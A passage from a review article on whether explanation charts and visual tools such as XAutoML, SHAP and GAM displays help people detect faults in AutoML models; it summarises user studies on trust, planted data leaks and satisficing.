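| Explanation that mentions race, gender and the two relevant facts | 10% |
| Explanation that mentions none of these | 70% |
| Explanation that mentions only the two relevant facts | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same answer as the model for at least 97% of defendants, which is excellent by the usual measure of accuracy. An explanation can match a model this closely while using different inputs, because one input can stand in for another. If two columns always hold the same value and a model uses only the first, an explanation that mentions only the second will match the model in every case. In loan data, a postcode can partly reveal an applicant's race, so a chart of important inputs might list the postcode and leave out race.

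Each percentage comes from only about ten people, and Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, which is not the purpose of ordinary dashboards. But they asked nearly the same question as the loan experiment, and the answers went from mostly no to mostly yes for a model that should not have been deployed. A rise in willingness to deploy is therefore not evidence that a model is good.

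People are harder to mislead when they can see a model fail. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers of very different accuracy and found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of them, and lowered trust in the best one. People distrusted the worst classifier, which was right only about 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it. Someone overseeing AutoML can't always see the failure, because a column that leaks the target makes a bad model look as accurate as the best classifier in that study.

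*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports a more direct test with 3,800 participants. Some saw how the model worked inside and others saw only its predictions, but the models were functionally identical, as in the loan experiment. Unlike in that experiment, the model sometimes made large mistakes. People who could see inside were worse at noticing and correcting them, apparently because they had too much information to take in. They were also no more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped them.

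### Attempts to repeat the result

Jenytin tested explanations for AutoML with 258 online workers, most of whom had never used AutoML. Participants forecast the use of intensive-care beds, saw the system's forecast and could then change their own. Jenytin randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. One had no explanation. Another used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to colour every input value by how much it had contributed to the forecast. A third gave a simpler explanation based on evidence from the data, and the last gave a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different forecast.

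| Explanation | Average trust, 1 to 5 | Switched to the system's forecast after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07 | 62% |
| SHAP | 3.86 | 50% |
| Evidence-based | 4.06 | 60% |
| Counterfactual | 4.18 | 57% |

Explanations had a small effect on reported trust, about a tenth as large as in the loan experiment by Jenytin's measure. The only clear difference between versions was that people trusted the system more with counterfactual explanations than with SHAP. The differences in switching were not statistically significant. Jenytin suggests that the forecasting task was harder than the loan task, and that an effect is easier to detect when each person sees both versions, as the students did.

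The system's forecasts were right in only six of the ten tasks, so a display that lowered trust may have been useful. People who switched less than half the time scored 13.1 points out of 20, compared with 11.5 for those who switched more often, but they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Jenytin concludes that designers should aim for calibrated trust.

Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used rules, charts or plain language to explain the output of Bayesian optimisation, a method that AutoML systems often use to tune settings. All three formats raised reported trust, but again this does not show whether the increase was justified. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* measured calibration by having 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions after one of five introductions to the system.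 Calibration was reliably affected only by the introduction disclosing that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the AI's answer a lot. The effect was limited to ratings of individual cases, and people did not become better calibrated as they saw more cases.

### What working users do

People who use AutoML in their jobs have ways of checking it that neither IBM experiment covered. Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 of them for *AutoML in The Wild* (2023). One, a software engineer in finance, runs the company's existing credit-scoring model alongside the AutoML model and investigates when the scores differ a lot. This check uses evidence from outside the results page, so it can expose an error that inflates every chart there. It would miss an error that both models share, and it could raise a false alarm when the new model's scores differ because they are more accurate.

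Some participants looked at how accuracy changed during training, or compared several runs with different settings. Several made their own charts, often for clients or executives, because the automatic ones were hard to understand. "Personally, I don't use visualization very much", said a machine learning engineer, who looked at the numbers directly but thought charts were best for reporting to clients. A chart serves that purpose if it raises trust, even if the model is unsound. One participant valued charts for checking the work. Their company's own AutoML platform displayed the search as it ran and compared tasks, which helped them decide which settings weren't worth trying.

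## Visual tools for inspecting the automated search

An ordinary AutoML results page covers the winning model but doesn't show which other pipelines the software tried, what each step did to the data, or whether the search ended too soon. Several research groups have built tools that show these things. XAutoML (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed. It runs inside JupyterLab, a programming environment that many data scientists already use, and opens the results of five AutoML libraries once a search has finished. It handles only classification of tabular data.

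### A session with XAutoML

Zöller and colleagues explain the tool through invented users, including Bob, a consultant who needs a model for a client. Bob starts with a ranked table of every pipeline, where the best ones differ in accuracy by less than 2%. Before choosing among them, Bob wants to know whether the search tried a wide enough range of pipelines, and opens a map that shows each pipeline as a dot, with similar pipelines close together.

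To draw the map, the software adds up the differences between the settings of each pair of pipelines. For a numerical setting, the difference is

|value 1 − value 2| / (allowed range × depth)

Depth is how far down the tree of choices a setting lies. Dividing by depth makes the choice of classifier (say, depth 1) count for more than the fine-tuning of that classifier (depth 2). For a choice between categories, the difference is 0 if the two pipelines made the same choice and 1/depth if they didn't. Suppose two pipelines both use k-nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar training cases, but one looks at 5 cases and the other at 15. If the allowed range is 1 to 21, the gap of 10 is divided by the range's width of 20 and the depth of 2, so the pipelines are 10/(20 × 2) = 0.25 apart. Two pipelines with different classifiers are at least 1 apart. The software then arranges the dots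 so that the distances on the map match these numbers as closely as possible.

A search usually starts by trying widely varied pipelines and later concentrates on the regions that scored well. Bob's dots are evenly scattered, and only one pipeline used a support vector machine, so he resumes the search without decision trees, which did badly. After the second run the dots form a cluster, and Bob concludes that the search was thorough. The cluster does show that the search has settled on certain kinds of pipeline, but if the data had a leaked column, a cluster could just as easily form around the pipelines that exploit the leak best.

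Bob then opens one of the best pipelines, which appears as a diagram of its steps. According to a chart of the most influential settings, the method for filling in missing values affected the score most. Bob clicks on that step to see the data it outputs, and tries other methods. A person could find a fault here, such as an age column in which every missing value has been replaced with the average age. However, XAutoML shows this data only as a table, where it is easy to overlook a spike that would be obvious in a good histogram. Zöller and colleagues deliberately left out data plots because people had asked for so many different ones, and instead let users export the data and draw their own.

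Another invented user, Alice, is a physician with no machine learning experience who wants to predict cardiovascular disease. The software recommends a model with 87% accuracy. Alice looks at its confusion matrix, a chart of important inputs, and a small decision tree that imitates the model's predictions. The model's second most important input is the patient's sex. She disagrees with this ranking, checks some individual patients, and chooses the next model on the list, which relies on chest pain during exercise.

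Zöller and colleagues present this as a successful check, but Alice may have rejected the better model, because sex is a well-established risk factor for cardiovascular disease. The decision tree could also mislead Alice about which inputs the model uses, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations misled law students.

### The XAutoML user study

Zöller and colleagues worked with the same 36 people before and after building the tool. Sixteen described themselves as data scientists, 11 as domain experts (people who know a field such as medicine but not necessarily machine learning) and nine as AutoML researchers. They came from fields including academia, computing, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, and many had never heard of AutoML. The team started recruiting among colleagues, fellow researchers and business contacts.

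Before the tool existed, these people ranked 24 kinds of information by their importance for trusting AutoML. Performance metrics came first, as in the IBM study. Domain experts put the meaning of the columns second, with an average rank of 7.9, compared with 16.4 among data scientists and 19.0 among AutoML researchers. People need to know what the columns mean to notice that a drug in the table comes after the diagnosis. None of the 24 kinds covered how the software splits the data for training and testing, so the study couldn't show whether people would again have ranked it near the bottom.

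Once the tool was ready, each person joined one of the researchers for an online session of about an hour. They first saw a notebook that showed the winning pipeline as text, its test error, and a chart of the error during the search. After rating five statements, they used XAutoML on the same data to complete at least 16 tasks, then rated the statements again. Domain experts worked with data from their own field, such as stroke records for people in healthcare.

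| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how good the model is | 3.23 | 4.49 | 1.47 |
| I understand what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 | 1.31 |
| I have enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 | 2.79 |
| I have an idea what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 | 0.76 |
| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 | 1.40 |

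The effect size is Cohen's d, the change divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. For trust, that is 1.23/0.87, or about 1.4. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The smallest effect was for understanding the search, where data scientists improved from 2.88 to 4.19 but domain experts only from 2.84 to 3.37. Many domain experts said they lacked the background to follow the search or weren't interested.

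Participants completed 96% of the tasks correctly. Most tasks involved finding a fact in the display, such as how many pipelines the software had tried, so the result shows that people could read the charts. In one task, which was closer to oversight, domain experts judged whether the model's predictions were sensible. The researchers counted 95% of their answers as correct, but had not planted any fault for them to find.

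By looking at the data after each step, some participants did find problems that nobody had planted, namely steps that were ineffective or superfluous. An example would be a step that fills in missing values in a table that has none. This is good evidence that the display can reveal something a results page doesn't show, since a useless step may leave the accuracy unchanged. But Zöller and colleagues don't report how many people found such steps or how many overlooked them. A useless step is also fairly harmless, so we can infer little from this about how well people would spot a leak.

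One participant, an AutoML researcher, found a more serious problem while using XAutoML to replay a search that was supposed to try longer and longer pipelines and then return to the best ones. The replay showed the search suddenly switching to very short pipelines and ignoring the longer ones. The researcher checked the code after the session and found a bug that forced the software to pick the shortest pipeline. The log file contained the same information, but XAutoML made the problem visible in under two minutes. The researcher knew how the search should have behaved, which most AutoML users don't.

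Most domain experts quickly rejected the model that the software had recommended. Zöller and colleagues conclude that the experts had identified invalid models. But nobody had established that the models were faulty, so some of the rejections may have been false alarms.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The increases in the ratings are too large and consistent to be chance, but they don't prove that XAutoML's displays were the cause. By the second questionnaire, participants had spent much of an hour thinking about the model while one of the tool's developers watched, and some participants already knew the team. They had also started from a notebook with hardly any charts, and Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that simpler charts might have produced the same improvement.

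A control group could show how much of the 1.2-point rise in trust came from XAutoML itself. Half the participants, chosen at random, would spend the same time on the same tasks with ordinary charts. If trust in that group rose from 2.8 to 3.7, XAutoML would account for only about 0.3 of the 1.2 points.

Even then, nobody would know whether the extra trust was justified. The statement was about AutoML models in general, and one good example is a weak reason to change one's mind about all of them. One participant made this point after validating the results in a single case, saying "I will not trust AutoML in general".

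Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. In the first questionnaire, people who knew less about machine learning tended to report a better understanding of what the model did (the correlation was −0.33). When the interviewer asked about it, they repeated the goal of the exercise and stayed convinced that the model would achieve it, even when challenged. If people can be wrong about their understanding before using a tool, their ratings afterwards aren't reliable evidence either.

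The main complaint was that XAutoML showed too much at once, and people needed about 40 minutes to get over this. Practitioners do ask for a lot of information. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 27 of them with open questions about what they would like to see, and the most common answer, from five people, was everything. But overload could also reduce the detection rate, as it apparently did in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiment.

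### ATMSeer, AutoAIViz and Model LineUpper

Three earlier tools each cover part of what XAutoML does. *ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) lets people watch and steer a search while it runs. *AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2020) draws each pipeline as a line across a series of vertical axes, one for each step and each score. *Model LineUpper* (Narkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares finished models.

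| Tool | What it displays | Participants | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAutoML | Pipelines, data after each step, the search, explanations of models | 36 people of mixed backgrounds | Trust and understanding before and after, task success |
| ATMSeer | Scores by algorithm and setting, live | 13 graduate students | Chart reading, ease of use, confidence in the chosen model |
| AutoAIViz | Steps, settings and scores of each pipeline, live | 10 data scientists | Chart reading, trust and understanding before and after |
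| Model LineUpper | Metrics, important inputs, cases on which models disagree | 14 data scientists | Usability, usefulness ratings, how people chose a model |

No study in the table used planted faults, so none of them gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

ATMSeer's main advantage is that it lets users control the search. In one demonstration, an expert let the software try 150 models and saw that one algorithm, extra trees, had done well in only three attempts. The expert limited the search to extra trees, and 30 models later the best score had risen from 0.887 to 0.906. Values from 0.7 to 1 then looked promising in the charts for one setting, although the expert's rule of thumb was about 0.3. After another 50 models within that range, the best score was 0.922. In 20 unattended searches of 250 models each, the score never reached 0.92.

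This evidence comes from one expert working on one artificial dataset. One practitioner surveyed by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also raised the risk that users who steer the search by its scores may "fish" for the results they want. If 200 models are equally good and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01, the one with the highest score will appear almost 0.03 better than it is. An unattended search has the same problem, but a person who keeps narrowing the search after looking at the scores adds more choices that depend on chance. Measuring how much of the gain is real requires fresh test data.

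Two experts also used ATMSeer to find a bias in the search. They saw that the software had tried neural networks far more often than extra trees, although the best scores were similar. The software treated each combination of an algorithm and its non-numerical options as a separate candidate for computing time, so an algorithm with 12 combinations could get about six times as many attempts as one with two. One of the experts had helped write an AutoML system. As with the bug that the researcher found using XAutoML, someone who knew how a search should work noticed that it was working differently.

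The 13 students in the ATMSeer study answered 99 of 104 factual questions correctly. Eleven were confident in the model they had chosen, and the other two wanted to check theirs with tools they knew. Wang and colleagues did not compare ATMSeer with a simpler display because they thought it unfair to test people on a system that lacked the necessary details. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the details improved people's choices.

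The ten data scientists who tried AutoAIViz gave 149 correct answers out of 170. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5, and their trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3. The increase in trust was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4. The study is therefore too small to distinguish no effect from one as large as XAutoML's. Sun and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that such a display improves trust.

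One question was which pipeline was best. Four people chose the one with the highest AUC. Five preferred a slightly less accurate pipeline that was twice as fast and had about half the disparity between groups of people. The last person chose a pipeline with no disparity, but its AUC was 0.5, no better than guessing. All the figures were on the screen, but to see why zero disparity is worthless on its own, a reader has to know that a model can achieve it by giving everyone the same score.

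In the Model LineUpper study, 14 participants compared 16 models that predicted whether a loan had a high or low grade. In one display, each dot is a loan, positioned by the probabilities that two models gave it. Users can select the loans that one model got right and the other got wrong, and see which inputs made the difference. A confusion matrix doesn't allow this because it doesn't identify individual cases. All the participants used the overall chart of important inputs, mostly to favour models whose main inputs seemed sensible to them, such as a credit score. Few looked at the inputs behind individual errors, and some thought the task wasn't complex enough to require doing so.

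The loan example may contain a data leak, because one of the inputs may reveal the grade. The lending company LendingClub graded the loans and set their interest rates by grade. The inputs included each loan's instalment, which depends on the interest rate, so a model that also has the loan's size and term could work out the grade from the instalment. A new applicant would have no instalment until the company had graded the loan. Narkar and colleagues suggest that one model made mistakes because it gave too little weight to the instalment and the term. If the instalment does reveal the grade, relying on it less was a strength. They don't mention this possibility or any participant who raised it, even though the instalment had its own panel in the chart.

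### Whether people use such charts at work

In all of these studies, researchers set aside time for people to look at charts. For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) instead interviewed 29 people in data science about what happens at work. Eight used AutoML themselves or through their team, 10 were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it. Participants said that good charts were difficult and slow to make and held up the automation, often for little benefit. One said that "the manual part, where you have to visualize something" was disappearing as much as possible.

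Crisan and Fiore-Gartland found in interviews that people often didn't consider charts worth the time. Both researchers work at Tableau, which sells charting software, so they had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But participants' experiences varied widely, and some findings rest on only a few people. The interviews also can't show whether charts would have caught mistakes.

The researchers suspect that charting tools fit badly with the other software people use. XAutoML runs inside JupyterLab to address this, and all but one of the participants who could program praised the integration. Those who couldn't program ignored it. Few participants were interested in refining the search, because most people with machine learning experience saw AutoML as a way to get a first model to improve by hand.

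Some of the people Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed used automatic results as a check. One team had looked at automatically generated graphs to make sure its results "made common sense", although executives had hoped for life-changing discoveries. Charts for clients can make this kind of checking harder. One person interviewed by Sun and colleagues said that too much technical detail confuses clients, and that leaving it out also stops others from copying the company's ideas.

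## Data scientists looking for planted faults with explanation charts

Unlike the researchers who tested XAutoML and similar tools, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in their data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, they put the faults in census data about people's incomes and watched data scientists use feature attribution charts to examine a model. These charts show how much each column of a table contributes to a model's predictions, much as a heatmap does for the regions of an image. The study used two kinds, one for generalised additive models and one for SHAP values.

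### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) scores each column separately and adds up the results:

score = base value + f(age) + g(education) + h(marital status) + …

The software learns each of these functions from the data. Each function depends on a single column, so the software can draw it as a curve or a set of bars, and the charts together show the whole model. When the model predicts a yes or a no, the score is usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. A score of zero means a 50% chance of a yes, and a positive score means a yes is more likely than a no.

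In this invented example, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base value | −1.5 |
| Age 45 | +0.6 |
| Master's degree | +0.9 |
| Married | +0.8 |
| Works 30 hours a week | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.5 |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, so the model predicts a high income.

A fault in one column can show up clearly in that column's chart. Suppose 1,000 people in the table are 38 years old and 300 of them are high earners. Someone then enters 38 as the age of 1,000 other people whose ages are missing, all of them high earners. Now 1,300 of the 2,000 people listed as 38 are high earners, so the share rises from 30% to 65%. In log-odds, it rises from −0.85 to 0.62, and the age curve will have a spike of up to about 1.5 at 38. This is also a data leak, because the false age reveals that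 a person earns a lot. If the test rows contain the same false ages, the model's test score will go up.

### SHAP values

Many models are too complex to chart one column at a time, because the effect of one column depends on the others. SHAP assigns each column a share of the credit for a single prediction. It uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payout fairly among cooperating players.

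Suppose a model's average prediction is a 20% chance of a high income, and it gives a married person with a degree 70%. If the software knew only that the person was married, the prediction would be 40%. If it knew only about the degree, the prediction would be 30%. The credit for each fact depends on which one the software learns first:

| Order | Credit for being married | Credit for the degree |
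|---|---|---|
| Married, then degree | +20 points | +30 points |
| Degree, then married | +40 points | +10 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +30 points | +20 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 50 points, which is the gap between the average prediction and this one. With five columns there are 120 possible orders, so software for real tables relies on shortcuts.

This way of sharing credit can hide an important column. If a table stores education twice, once as a name and once as a number, whichever copy comes first gets all the credit, so on average each gets half. Education worth 20 points would appear as two columns worth 10 points each, and both would rank below a column worth 15.

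Software for both methods offers three displays. One ranks the columns by their average importance. Another shows how the contribution of one column changes with its value, which for SHAP is called a dependence plot. The third breaks down a single prediction, as in the two tables above. The false ages would be obvious only in the chart of the age column, since a ranking would show only that age matters. Yet *CLE-SH* (2024) reviewed recent medical papers that used SHAP and found that 81.8% had no dependence plot and that researchers mostly used SHAP to rank columns. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) adds that the right way to interpret SHAP values depends on the model.

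### Eleven data scientists and six problems

To choose realistic faults, Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they faced in their work. Six problems came up, and the researchers built all of them into an exercise with the Adult Income dataset, a public table from the 1994 US census.

Eleven data scientists each received a notebook with the data, a trained model and some charts, along with a printed tutorial on those charts. The researchers randomly gave six a GAM and the other five a more complex model with SHAP charts. The two models were about equally accurate. Participants explored freely and then answered ten questions, including one about each problem.

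| Problem | What participants faced | Identified by |
|---|---|---|
| False ages | An age of 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Education stored twice | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
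| Limits of debugging from single cases | A request to improve the model using 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Participants did best on the last two problems, which depend least on reading a chart correctly. Anyone who knows the data is from 1994 can question whether it describes today's incomes. The 11 participants had 44 chances to notice one of the four faults in the data itself, and did so 11 times (25%).

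Even this figure overstates participants' success, because the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing, and the questions directed attention to the faulty columns. To get credit for identifying the false ages, a participant only had to express some doubt when asked how age related to income. In real work, nobody would ask that question. In the lineup experiment described earlier, people with no training in data science picked out the right chart 59% of the time when they knew they were looking for a spike.

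One participant with GAM charts did see that 38 had the largest effect of any age, and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP chart about age, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test was bound to agree with the chart because both used the same false ages. To check the chart, the participant needed evidence from outside the table, or at least a count of how many people were 38.

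On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some relied on the tools' reputation. One said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right". A few were more critical. One noticed that the axes of different charts had different scales. Many others overlooked this and misjudged how much each column contributed.

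The study is good evidence that data scientists can miss large faults even with the relevant chart in front of them, but its detection rate of four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Every participant saw the same faulty table, so the study couldn't measure the false alarm rate. No one worked without charts, so the charts may have helped a little, made no difference or done harm.

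### The survey with scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and types of chart. Participants saw the charts in an online questionnaire and could not explore the data themselves. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw scrambled ones, in which the researchers had rearranged the column names so that the least important columns appeared most important and vice versa.

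People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the drop was larger with GAM charts than with SHAP charts. So they paid some attention to what the charts showed. But they were about as likely as the other participants to rate the model ready to deploy, and few people in any group wrote that they suspected a problem. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model ready, 14% were neutral, and 18% gave it a low rating for readiness.

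Scrambling may still have had a small effect on willingness to deploy. With about 100 people in each group, the survey was likely to detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. The overall level of approval is more worrying, because even the people with accurate charts were looking at a model that had been trained on false ages and was by then 26 years out of date. Every version of the model had these faults, so the survey can't show whether the charts would have led people to approve sound models more often than faulty ones.

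Participants' written comments suggest how a chart can support a wrong conclusion. One person with scrambled SHAP charts listed the features of a predicted high earner, including being white and married, and said they made "actual sense". Another, with real charts, approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they inherit assets. An imaginative reader can justify almost any pattern this way. Others were suspicious of the same evidence. One asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

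The researchers also asked people to explain the axis that shows each column's score. They graded an answer as superficial if it only repeated the axis title.

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One column | Ranking of columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Superficial | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong or missing | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

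Many participants thought the scores in the charts were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Asking people to define the scores is a strict test, since a person can notice a spike without being able to define log-odds. But someone who mistakes the score for a prediction can't tell how much the spike matters. Participants also expected too much of the tools, such as automatic checks for social biases in the data.

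In this survey, people who used GAM charts answered more questions about the charts correctly, felt more confident and found the work less demanding than people who used SHAP charts. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings for readiness. But one participant with only two months' experience worried that the spike in the late thirties described "a very specific group of people", and one with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled charts.

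### A fault that people recognise

Feature attribution charts can lower trust in a bad model when the fault is easy to recognise. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Their model, built from the same census data, recommended loans to men more often than to women. Each participant worked through seven scenarios, with a chart for each recommendation. Six scenarios showed one applicant each, and the other compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations.

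In the first part of the study, the researchers compared six kinds of chart. People understood the model better when the chart stated the size and direction of each column's effect. These charts, which included two SHAP displays, had an average comprehension score of 39.0, compared with 23.5 for charts that left readers to work out the effects themselves. The charts that people understood better also made them more aware of the bias and less trusting of the model.

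Further experiments varied one thing at a time. When the researchers made the model fairer, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations, as it should if trust is calibrated. But trust also rose, by 0.19 standard deviations, when they redesigned only the chart so that people perceived less bias. People understood the model almost as well after the redesign as before.

Kaufman and colleagues' participants had much less training than the data scientists who overlooked the false ages, but their task was easier. The questionnaire asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", the charts listed sex by name, and most people know that a lender shouldn't use it. An age of 38 doesn't look improper, so to find the false ages a person has to notice that the effect at 38 is too sudden, wonder how the data came to be that way, and check. Kaufman and colleagues' study measured how people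 perceived and trusted the model, and did not count how many faulty models they rejected.

### Working without ready-made charts

The 2020 study had no comparison group without charts. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They randomly assigned 119 people, who averaged more than three years of machine learning practice, to five groups. All worked in an online notebook with the census data and a trained model.

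One group had ordinary GAM charts and another had SHAP charts. Two groups had interactive dashboards, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, in which they could filter the data, compare people and edit a person's details to see how the prediction changed. The remaining group had no ready-made explanations, but could write code to produce their own and open hints that supplied some of the code.

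Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which column they would remove from the model, which age range was most likely to have a high income, and why the model had made a wrong prediction about a particular person.

| Group | Correct answers | Time for the questions | Mental effort, 1 to 7 | Hints opened, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 | 3.1 |
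| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The group without ready-made charts did better than each of the others, by statistically significant margins. Kaur and colleagues had expected the dashboards to encourage careful thought, but people who used them were no more accurate than people with static charts, and they found the work harder. One dashboard user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". XAutoML's users also complained about seeing too much at once.

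Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so a person who chose at random would score 40% on average. The four groups with charts averaged 42%, with a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 46%, so their scores can't be distinguished from random guessing.

The kinds of answer they chose tell us a little more. One correct option gave the best reasoning, and the other was correct but also easy to reach by a common assumption. Two wrong options were plausible, one because it matched the most eye-catching part of a chart and the other because it fitted a stereotype about income. The last option was plainly wrong. The published totals imply the following shares:

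| Kind of answer | Random guessing | No ready-made charts | Four groups with charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, best reasoning | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Correct and easy to reach | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 6% | 15% |

People with charts avoided the plainly wrong option slightly more often than they would have by guessing, so they took in some information. But the group without ready-made charts chose the best answer more than twice as often as the group with charts.

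### How far the comparison can be trusted

The groups differed in more than their charts. People without ready-made charts spent at least four times as long on the questions, and far more of them read documentation and wrote their own code. Their higher accuracy may have come from the extra time, the coding or the absence of charts. Kaur and colleagues would reply that ready-made charts are the reason the other groups hurried. That is possible, but testing it would require keeping everyone working for 20 minutes. If people with charts then also scored 59%, the remedy would be to slow them down rather than take the charts away.

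The questions also put chart users at a disadvantage. In one, participants saw the breakdown of a single prediction without the result and had to say what the model had predicted. One wrong option was that the person had a low income because the base value was strongly negative. In the GAM example above, the base value of −1.5 would likewise be the longest bar on the chart, although the total is positive. The researchers wrote such options to catch people who skim. This is a sensible way to study skimming, but it lowers scores more for people who see the chart immediately than for those who don't. With more neutral wrong options, the gap between the groups might have been smaller.

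The comparison group also had some access to charts. Its hint for the question about the hidden prediction contained the same kind of chart that the other groups saw from the start. Members of this group opened about three of the five hints on average, so it is more accurate to say that they had to ask for a chart. The hints can't explain the whole difference, because dashboard users opened just as many and still scored close to 40%. But the hints differed between groups, and some of the comparison group's hints included useful code.

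The study's main limitation as evidence about oversight is that participants did not have to find a fault. The researchers again planted false ages and used a table with education stored twice, but they only asked participants afterwards to rate how likely it was that the data contained errors of these kinds. The 59% and the 42% therefore measure understanding of the data and the model, not the rate at which participants detected faults.

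In those ratings, people who answered more questions correctly were more likely to think that the data had errors (the correlation was 0.30), less confident in their own answers (−0.25) and less willing to use the data and model in practice (−0.28). These relationships are weak, and the group without ready-made charts may account for much of them, since it was both more accurate and more cautious than the rest. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. That survey mostly tested whether people could read a fact off a chart. Confidence may reflect that skill fairly well but be a poor guide to whether someone has drawn the right conclusion about the model.

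### Satisficing

Kaur and colleagues explain their results with what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Simon argued that people have too little time, information and mental capacity to compare every option, so they settle for one that is good enough. For example, someone ordering dinner through an app may choose a popular dish without reading the whole menu. Satisficing is often reasonable, and whether it works depends on the rule of thumb people use to decide what is good enough.

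In this account, a ready-made chart gives users a plausible answer within seconds, and they stop there. Someone who sees that high earners tend to be about 38 thinks of a reason, such as mid-career promotions, and moves on. Someone who has to write code to get the same chart has no quick answer and handles the data along the way, which gives them more chances to notice that far too many people are the same age.

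The time and effort figures for static charts fit this account well. People with these charts worked quickly, opened few hints and reported less effort. Some wrote that the charts matched what "common sense would suggest".

Kaur and colleagues registered ten predictions in advance, five for static charts and five for dashboards. The results supported all five for static charts and none for dashboards. They had predicted that dashboard users would spend longer, find the work easier and answer more accurately than the group without ready-made charts. They suggest that these users satisficed out of frustration because the dashboards were so demanding. That may be true, but the theory then attributes hasty answers to both easy and hard tasks, so it needs a new experiment to support it.

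The answers are weaker evidence for satisficing than they seem. Kaur and colleagues point out that people with charts chose plausible options 60% of the time, but three of the five options counted as plausible, so random guessing would produce the same rate. They also report that people who found their tools more usable put in less effort and opened fewer hints, and treat this as a sign of satisficing. But even careful users would need less effort and fewer hints with an easy tool.

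Weak incentives are another possible explanation. The participants received a $25 gift card whatever their score, so they had little reason to spend 20 minutes on the questions if a chart seemed to provide the answers in four minutes. Data scientists whose own model is about to go into use might look harder. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that paying for correct answers could improve performance, though they think the payment would have to be substantial for people with full-time jobs.

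If satisficing is the cause, making charts clearer will not be enough, and could make matters worse by giving people a good-enough answer sooner. Kaur and colleagues propose, but did not test, tools that require moderate work from the user, for example by combining charts with coding or highlighting what is uncertain. In the group without ready-made charts, extra work went along with better answers, but few organisations would accept a process that takes more than four times as long unless it also caught more faults.

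### Experts and novices

The two Kaur studies differ on whether experience helps. In the 2020 survey, experienced people read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 study, they were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer suggested by the chart, but no less likely to satisfice (settle for a good-enough answer).

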